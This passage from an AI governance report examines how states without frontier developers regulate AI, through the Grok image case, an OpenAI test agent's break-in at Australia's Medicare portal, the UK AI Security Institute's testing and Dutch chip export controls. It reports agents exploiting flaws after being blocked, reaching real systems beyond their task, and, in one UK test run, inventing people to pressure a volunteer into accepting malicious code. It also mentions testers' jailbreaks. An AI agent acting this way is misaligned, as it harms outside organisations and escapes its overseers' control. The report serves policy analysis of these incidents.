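The British and EU laws could apply before anyone was harmed. Ofcom says the Online Safety Act requires a platform to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes a similar duty on the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. A proper assessment in December would have had to consider how people would use a tool that edits photographs of strangers.

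Both regulators are still working out whether X met these duties. By October Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued even a provisional finding. The Commission's case seems to have been open in early December, when Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it has. A platform that expects to wait a year for a verdict has little reason to delay a popular feature. Slow enforcement could weaken a rule addressed to the developer just as easily.

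Since the start of December, a rule that EU legislators added to the AI Act has banned tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Commissioner Virkkunen said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect their users from such tools. Unlike an order to take down pictures, the ban applies to the product before anyone has used it on a victim.

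It may still miss most of the trade. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found traces of 50, including about one in six of the women. But manipulated images of only eight members were live on the sites. For 22, they found "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing tool beside the politician's portrait or biography. Many of the remaining traces were old entries in search results.

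Even so, Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, which are not subject to the EU's strongest duties. X was an easier target because it is large, has European users and revenue to lose, and has an owner who also controls Grok's developer. For the small sites, Shultz and colleagues propose making app stores, payment companies, hosting firms and domain registrars responsible for checking whom they serve. European regulators can often reach these firms even when they can't reach the site's owner.

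### The case for concentrating on use

The state where harm happens usually has police, courts and regulators who can act without permission from Washington or Beijing. Mistral's Arthur Mensch favoured regulating how AI is used because he wanted to keep rules off developers like his own. Writers on middle powers favour it because most countries have few choices about building AI but many about adopting it.

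Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, even though they do not control whether or how companies build it. Dean Ball has advised the White House on AI. The summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation lists questions about how such a country can secure access to foreign models, reform its public services and find a profitable place in the AI economy. Another question is how to support citizens when income moves from workers to owners of capital, and from their country to the countries that build AI.

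The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that only 32 countries have data centres built for AI, and that the United States has about 75% of the computing capacity. Because capacity is so concentrated, the institute defines sovereignty as a country's ability to choose how it uses AI. It recommends that governments secure access to the best models, adopt them widely, pool their buying power and train people to evaluate them. It still wants countries to have some computing capacity at home for health care and national security. It also advises governments to buy systems that work with one another, so that they are not locked in to one supplier. A ministry that can easily change supplier can drop a model that behaves badly, which gives it some influence over harm without a new law.

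Both papers are mostly about prosperity, and their recommendations don't show whether adoption makes people safer. Wider use also exposes more people to any faults a model has.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) deals more directly with who should decide. Suppose an AI agent at a bank is about to send a large payment. The developer knows the model's failings best, but doesn't know the bank's contracts or who has approved the transfer, and won't lose the money if the payment is a mistake. Wang calls this problem "authority without consequence" and would give the final say over such actions to the organisation that deploys the agent. The bank would check whether each action was allowed and record the agent's assumptions, who approved the action and what happened. Wang works for a company in Toronto and is promoting this record-keeping scheme, so the paper may oversell it.

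An outside state can use this principle because the bank is within its reach. Its regulator can require human approval for large payments whichever country the model comes from. But Wang's rule assumes that the deployer bears the consequences. In the Grok case, X and its users made the decisions, while the women in the pictures bore the consequences. Even Wang accepts strong controls on developers for the most dangerous capabilities.

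### What states without a frontier developer have put into law

Most outside states already focus on how AI is used, whether or not they chose to. The best evidence is an August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues. Five researchers searched laws, regulations, guidance, national strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July. They picked the jurisdictions for regional spread, and partly for the languages they could read, so the study's percentages do not describe outside states in general.

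The researchers admitted a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions responded to risks specific to such models. They then looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluating models or checking claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses, abilities or outcomes, and detecting breaches
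- reporting serious incidents

Each relevant section of a document normally became one record. The team coded who bore the duty, how firmly it was worded, what kind of legal instrument contained it and, for a prohibition, what it targeted. An empty cell means that a completed search found nothing. AI tools helped with much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The team left out defence, national security and court judgments.

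They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and nearly half are recommendations. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 concern what people do with a system, 24 concern what the system can do, and 13 concern a harmful result. About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability.

Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on testing, of which six are binding. They conclude that only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but their detailed findings count two binding provisions that apply to developers, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act on AI (Article 30, which covers both developers and deployers). They don't explain the discrepancy, so South Korea is best treated as a possible exception. The result on incident reporting is clearer, because no developer outside the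 EU has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

States write rules on use largely because existing criminal law, online safety rules and financial supervision can stretch to cover AI. About four in five of the public bodies in the study existed before they took on a role in AI. An advantage of using existing bodies is that they can influence companies with guidance that isn't law. Banks tend to follow such guidance because they will soon have to deal with their supervisor again. In Chile, an expert told the team, companies at first resisted a recommendation from the consumer agency, but chatbots on shopping sites there now tell customers that they are AI.

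The study can't show how often this happens, because it records what the documents require, not whether anyone complies. The texts give some reason for doubt, since more than half of the prohibitions don't mention any way of detecting a breach, and the rest usually leave the regulated company to monitor itself.

### Which harms rules on use can reach

Rules on use work best against harm from employers' decisions. If a company in Lyon replaces its accounts department with an AI agent, the employer, the workers and the labour court are all in France. French law can require consultation and redundancy pay no matter who trained the model. France can tax the company, but it can't easily tax a foreign developer on its share of the savings, which is the problem Leicht and Ball raise. Using an open-weight model makes little difference, because the employer is just as easy to find.

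Rules on use partly limit the harm from sexualised images. A state can prosecute the person who makes a picture, fine the platform that spreads it and press app stores to remove the tool. These measures changed Grok within weeks, but only after it had made millions of pictures, and a victim cannot be sure that every copy has gone. They are weaker against an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, because the police may learn of the pictures only when they circulate. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which would give prosecutors a clearer offence but would not remove the copies of the models that people already have. The developer could have done more before release, for example by removing sexual material from the training data.

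Rules on use can do little to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Making the weapon is already a crime almost everywhere, and someone willing to kill thousands of people is unlikely to be deterred by a further offence of misusing a chatbot. The maker may also be in another country. The risk depends on the model's knowledge and safeguards, which the developer largely settles before release. Schwab and colleagues found just one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, although some states may have others in defence law, which the study left out. To reduce this risk, a state needs duties on developers like those in the EU AI Act, or a way to persuade the developer or its host government. It needs the same to prevent accidents during a developer's own tests.

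## The Medicare breach in Australia: harm from an AI agent outside its control

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later. The breach may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

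### What the agent was doing

OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and expected it to use published statistics (TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then tried Medicare's statistics portal, an old system where researchers look up aggregate figures. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a flaw and used it to get in. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

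OpenAI had not released the model. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a review of the incident describe it as "non-public", and OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says the breach occurred during "internal training and evaluation". The agent also lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

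Albanese called the direct effects minor, and the evidence so far supports that. Part of the weakness was in Australia's own security. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and agreed that the government might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

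The government also depended on OpenAI to learn what its agents had accessed. When the news broke, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that their visits to three other government websites looked "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health system and retrieved settings and survey statistics. Another had extracted hidden details of a fire-history database in New South Wales. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites.

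### Eighty-four days without notice

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach either for the first 54 of the 84 days between the breach and the email. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, during a search through billions of past test and training runs that OpenAI began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A duty to report incidents would not have helped before then. Australia could have learned of the breach in that period only if OpenAI had monitored its agents better or if Medicare's own defences had detected the intrusion.

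OpenAI then waited another 30 days. Kwon told the inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, that its response "was not good enough", and that it had learned to give notice even with partial information. A reporting deadline would have helped.

The Australian government lost more time after that. OpenAI emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

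Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September to discuss working together on advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks by then, though Altman may not have. Australia got this meeting without having an AI developer of its own, which people who make the bargaining argument might expect to be difficult. It received no formal notice of the breach until about a week after the meeting.

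### Other agents that reached real systems

Several other tests by AI developers went wrong in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. In September OpenAI described six more of its cases (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records.

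The attacks on Hugging Face and by Gemini happened in tests of hacking ability, which a developer can try to run on a sealed network. The Medicare agent needed the internet to look up health statistics, so a rule requiring developers to isolate cyber tests would not have prevented the breach. A rule on which websites an untested agent may contact, or on how closely staff must watch it, might have prevented it.

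### Whether Washington did any better

OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites that summer. The company disclosed this in late September, the Associated Press reported, at about the same time as Albanese's announcement. The US government may have heard privately before then, because OpenAI was already in regular contact with it about releasing new models. But there is no public evidence that the US, as OpenAI's host country, was told before Australia.

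OpenAI's agents also probed American government sites, even though the company is based in the United States. Probing is less serious than the breach in Australia, but that difference could just as easily come from better-defended American sites as from any American influence over the company.

Any host state can learn from its developers only what they know themselves. Hugging Face, an American company, announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI says it did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, OpenAI could not have warned the US government even if the law had required it to.

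The United States does have stronger powers to act afterwards. It can search a developer's offices and compel its engineers to testify, whereas Australia relied on Kwon flying to Sydney and Anthropic's staff joining the hearing by video. The United States could also order a developer to stop testing agents on the open internet, but it settled for the voluntary accord of 29 September. The control argument is therefore right about what a host state could do here, but Americans got little visible protection from those powers.

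### Why rules on use did not help

Rules on use depend on someone choosing to use a model, and on the state being able to reach that person or the product. Medicare had not bought the agent, and no Australian customer had given it a task. Banning OpenAI's products from every Australian school and ministry would not have affected the test. Wang's proposal to give the organisation that deploys an agent the final say over its actions would not have helped either, because that organisation was OpenAI.

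Someone who favours regulating use could answer that OpenAI was the user, since it ran the agent, and breaking into a computer is illegal in Australia whatever tool the intruder uses. But computer-crime offences usually require intent to gain access without permission, and whoever asked about skin medicines presumably had no such intent. Government sources thought from the start that OpenAI had probably not broken Australian law, according to an ABC report relayed by The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

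Nobody tested that view in court. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that it had received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation. The government was the victim and could have made a report. Its lawyers may have advised against it, or ministers may not have wanted to prosecute a company whose investment they were seeking.

Other existing laws were no more useful. Privacy law protects personal information, and the agent apparently took none. Australia requires some operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. But that duty falls on the organisation under attack, which in this case didn't know anything had happened.

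### What Australia did next

In December 2025, the government dropped earlier plans for tougher rules on high-risk AI and said that it would rely on existing law (TimesLIVE's *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025)). It changed course in July 2026, when it promised national AI standards and created an Office of AI to oversee them. The breach cannot have prompted this change because, although it had already happened, even OpenAI had not yet found it. But the breach gave Albanese a strong example in September, when Australia joined more than 20 other states in calling for control of frontier AI.

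The breach had a clearer effect on what the government plans to put into the standards. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the review and announced a new AI safety regulator. Ministers want frontier developers to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government quickly of incidents
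- let independent evaluators examine their models
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

The first of these duties would apply to internal tests, which the EU AI Act may not cover. The fourth would help with a case like this only if evaluators examined a model before the developer gave it access to the internet. An examination just before release would have come too late.

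The review also asks officials to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit the offence if its model did harm that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone meant to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A court would still have to decide what steps were reasonable, so it would need evidence about how developers test their agents. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

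Criminal liability might also make incidents harder to discover. Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. A company that could face prosecution over the results has a reason not to search so thoroughly. The review partly addresses this by proposing that the government explore protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. But if those protections were too generous, a developer could escape punishment for careless testing by reporting each accident on time.

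None of this is law yet. The recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026), and ministers plan to introduce a bill in 2027. When a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed rules, Albanese did not directly answer. So far, Australia has received an apology and some promises. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and Anthropic said it would already notify Australia "within a matter of days, or sooner".

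### How far market access goes

The planned duties would apply to frontier developers that "wish to operate in Australia", according to a ministers' statement in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. OpenAI has reasons to accept such a condition. It opened a Sydney office in December 2025, when Australia was among its ten largest markets for paying subscribers (Mediaweek's *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company’s ‘code red’ call*). The government could also put notification deadlines in its own contracts with AI companies. This would not need a new law but would bind only the government's suppliers.

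But a developer's agent can reach an Australian website even if the developer has no customers in Australia. If OpenAI left the country to avoid the new rules, it would lose its subscribers there, and its agents could still break into Medicare. A Chinese company with no Australian business would have even less to lose. Control over market access therefore gives Australia more influence over the products its people use than over a foreign developer's accidents.

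Better defences work against any intruder, including criminals, who will not report their own breaches. Officials have ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, and the minister responsible has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. These measures would make another accidental breach less likely, though they do not change how OpenAI tests its models.

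Australia's cybersecurity agencies have asked the government to let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models in Australia, so that the government gains "access and influence" over them. This would give Australia some of a host state's powers without the cost of a national developer. Inspectors could visit the data centre, and a court could order the company to hand over its records. But OpenAI would choose which models to train there and could run its riskier tests elsewhere. A government competing for data centres also has a reason to be lenient with their owners, much as France was with Google. An Australian frontier developer would have given the state more control over that developer's tests, but none over the OpenAI test that reached Medicare.

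The new regulator would rely on the AI Safety Institute for technical expertise. Under the national AI plan of December 2025, the institute had A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the people qualified to test the models will come from.

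## The UK AI Security Institute: examining models without building them

The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before public release. Australia modelled its own AI Safety Institute on the British one, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Britain has no frontier developer of its own, so the institute's record is good evidence on the knowledge argument, the idea that a state has to build AI to understand it.

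### Staff, money and access

The AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, how fast AI was advancing. The institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing capacity. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* profile reprinted in The Star. That is roughly a ninth of the British institute's budget, although the US government can also test AI under military rules.

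Some of the institute's leaders used to work for the companies it now examines. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Below the senior posts, the highest salary is £145,000 a year, and many staff turned down packages worth millions to work there.

The institute gets access to models by agreement, since no British law obliges a developer to submit one. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. OpenAI still gave the institute's testers unfinished versions of its safeguards in 2025, along with models with some guardrails removed and the written reasoning of the AI systems that watch for misuse, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).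 Someone attacking ChatGPT from outside has none of these, so the testers can find faults that an outsider would probably miss.

Google DeepMind makes Britain an unusual outside state. British law applies to its London offices and researchers, but Washington could put pressure on its American owner, much as it did on Anthropic in June. The University of Cambridge's *Policy Brief* warns that British innovation builds capabilities for overseas businesses, and DeepMind fits that description. Still, the institute can hire people from the company, whose presence probably helped Sunak secure a meeting with the other two chief executives. Norway and Chile have no comparable company. Other outside states shouldn't count on repeating Britain's successes, and they probably can't get anything from a developer that Britain can't.

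### Two evaluations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its own results six days later. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. One test simulated an attack on a company's network, in 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

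A real attack would be harder than the simulation, where nobody was defending the network and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A newer version of Mythos later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

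Ministers used the April results within days, and did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of how dangerous its model was. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* warned companies that, by the institute's estimate, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight.

In July the institute had its own accident during a hacking exercise, which its staff ran 122 times using seven models. They gave the agents internet access to download tools, and turned off the developers' misuse filters to test the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software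 project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

The 19 actions can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because most came from a single agent pursuing one plan. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But agents overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed.

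The institute accepts part of the blame. Its staff had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then shut down every run within an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after finding out, whereas OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about Medicare. A government that copies the institute therefore also takes on the risk of causing an accident, but it can correct its own testers' procedures without asking a foreign company.

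### What developers changed

The best-documented changes concern OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, the institute's testers looked for ways around these safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that summer. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. They wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says it responded to some by fixing the product and to others by changing how it enforces its policies or by retraining its classifiers.

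Anthropic made a bigger change. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company says that government testers found a general method of hiding harmful exchanges from its safeguards, and that it restructured the safeguards instead of blocking only that method. It doesn't say whether the British or the American testers found the method, so Britain can claim only part of the credit.

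Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, and theirs are the only detailed accounts. But they admit to specific faults in their own products, which companies are usually reluctant to do. The institute's measurements also suggest progress. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Developers have their own reasons to improve safeguards, so the institute did not cause all of this progress. Its testers also still get past the safeguards, and in spring 2026 they needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

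These repairs protect users everywhere, and an outside state helped bring them about both before and after release. That is more influence than the control argument allows. However, no public evidence shows that any developer has delayed or cancelled a release because of the institute. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos Preview when the institute published its results.

The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The Next Web reported that with the classifiers switched off, the model carried out a simulated attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. OpenAI may have been right to release Astra, since the public version has classifiers. If the institute had disagreed, it could have objected but not blocked the release.

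### Washington goes first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it. This had never happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's reason: "Because they're American companies". That week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed at the United Nations that the institute take a leading role in AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

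The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models, including Astra (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that after weeks of work with Washington and the developers, the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

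The White House needed only to ask, and Anthropic appears to have complied. This supports a narrower version of the knowledge argument, that a host state can see its developers' models first and decide how long its allies wait. If Britain had its own frontier developer, the institute could have counted on examining that company's models, and the government might have offered Washington early access to them in exchange for access to American ones. But Mythos 5.1 would still have been an American model, so the White House could still have made Britain wait for it.

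### What the institute doesn't see and can't do

The knowledge argument is weak on expertise. Somebody has to build frontier models for testers to learn how they work, but a state can hire testers who learned elsewhere. Hosting developers does not make a government well informed either, as the US government found in June when Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

The argument that a country must build frontier AI is stronger when it concerns information that developers keep private. The Star reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train the leading models. The institute's website claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches, which may refer mostly to safeguards. Either way, its testers usually get a model when it is finished or nearly finished. OpenAI's agents broke into Medicare and Hugging Face during the company's internal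 work, which no British official was observing. A country that hosts a developer could insist on observing such work, although the United States has not done so.

The institute also has no power to act on what it finds. It can't order a repair or delay a release, and when Narayan addressed developers in October, he could only appeal to them: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026)). Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found the same limit on almost every body that evaluates models.

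There is a case for leaving the institute as it is, because a company will hesitate to give an unguarded model to officials who could ban it. That may be partly why Britain was testing Mythos before the EU was. But the institute could keep testing by agreement while a separate regulator acted on its reports. Developers might then share less, though that seems better than finding a serious fault and having no way to get it fixed. Anthropic itself proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that frontier developers answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results" of their tests.

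### Incident reports and evaluators on the inside

In August Narayan told Reuters he would consider making pre-release tests compulsory if that would help keep the public safe. His October plans were more modest. The government would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to have serious AI incidents and near misses identified and reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes ministers as still considering how to make such reports mandatory.

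Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that the duty to report might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). If so, Britain would repeat the weakness in Australian law that the Medicare breach exposed. A duty on developers would be far more useful, because the institute would learn which internal tests had gone wrong and could use near misses to decide where to look next.

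Developers have promised access that could go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside frontier developers, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could watch training and internal tests as they happen. In June, one might have asked why an agent without the usual safeguards had access to the open internet.

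Whether this helps other countries depends on who the evaluators are and whom they may tell. After September, the White House seems very unlikely to welcome British officials into OpenAI's offices. An independent organisation such as METR seems more likely, and it could be nearly as useful to Britain or Australia if its contract allowed it to warn any government whose systems an agent had reached. No law requires the companies to keep these promises, so they could end the arrangement if an evaluator became inconvenient.

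### Copying the institute

Most middle powers could afford a similar institute. The allied frontier model that Leicht describes would cost about 1,400 times as much each year as the UK institute does. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, and shares its methods. In May 2026 it agreed to exchange research and information on frontier capabilities with its Australian counterpart (UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). On 12 November Britain signed a statement with Norway, which had helped to lead a joint call, not joined by Britain, for control of frontier models. The two countries intend to share good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do, but the statement creates no legal obligations (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

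A cheaper version of the institute could mislead the government that relied on it. The institute warned in July that tests with small computing budgets can understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). Mythos Preview, for example, was still improving when it reached the limit the institute had set. A poorer institute could run the same simulation, stop it earlier and report that the model can't take over a network.

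Access is the hardest part for other countries to copy. Narayan told Reuters that only Britain and the United States had access to models before release, and he called Britain's access "really, really unique". Developers also have a legitimate reason to limit access, because each additional government that has a model without safeguards is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it.

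A newcomer could still learn a good deal without special access. It could test closed models after release as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on, and download open-weight models to test however it liked. Criminals can run open-weight models without an account, so a government has good reason to know what those models can do. But Norway would need Anthropic's agreement to examine the next Mythos before release, and Anthropic would probably ask Washington first.

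## The Netherlands and chip-making machines: leverage from a supplier

Britain depends on American developers for access to their models, and those developers depend indirectly on ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips in commercial quantities, and the Dutch government decides whether it may sell them to China. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, so it is a good test of whether control over an essential supplier can substitute for having one.

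### From machine to training run

Chip factories print circuits with light. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the wafer. The factory repeats this many times, building the chip layer by layer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres, which suits chips up to the generation the industry calls 7-nanometre. The leading AI chips belong to later generations, which need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nanometres.

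*Challenges to Chokepoints* describes how hard this light is to produce. A laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to 220,000 degrees. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine steers it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make.

ASML owes its monopoly partly to luck. When the US Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to carry on. The consortium admitted ASML, while tensions with Japan kept out its rivals Nikon and Canon. ASML then bought the leading American lithography company and became the only lithography firm with access to the American patents. Developing EUV has cost tens of billions of dollars, and a newcomer would also need engineers with years of experience keeping the machines running. Canon has long worked on a method that stamps circuits onto the wafer instead, but the stamps still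 wear out.

ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year and sells them to a few chipmakers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which makes chips designed by Nvidia and others. Other companies combine the chips with memory and build them into servers. A developer can start training once enough servers are running in a data centre.

If deliveries stopped, developers would notice only after a long delay. Suppose a factory needs six months to install and adjust a new machine and three to four months to process a wafer, and that packaging the chips and installing the servers takes another six months. On these rough assumptions, developers would start to have fewer chips than they otherwise would about fifteen months after the stop. Supply would still grow after that, but more slowly, because the machines already delivered would keep working.

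Ending maintenance would do more damage. Yields at Chinese factories that use ASML's DUV machines would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). EUV machines are more delicate and might deteriorate sooner. Wafers take another nine or ten months to become working servers, so developers would face a real shortage after roughly two years. They could delay it further by outbidding phone makers for the chips the factories still produced. By comparison, the US order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign users in an evening.

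### Who wanted the restrictions

The Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, at the last minute and under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese factories instead bought DUV machines, which the Netherlands did not yet restrict.

In October 2022 Washington restricted exports of American chip-making tools and pressed its allies to do the same. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, replied that the United States couldn't simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too". The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023. From that September, ASML needed a licence to export its most advanced DUV machines outside the EU.

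Tweakers' *Nederlandse regering breidt exportverbod voor ASML-duv-machines uit* lists the three aims Schreinemacher gave parliament: to prevent unwanted uses such as military ones, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. These were real Dutch interests, but they don't explain the timing. Dylan interviewed senior former Dutch and American officials and concluded that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. One of the Americans said the Netherlands did it "because the United States was forcing them to".
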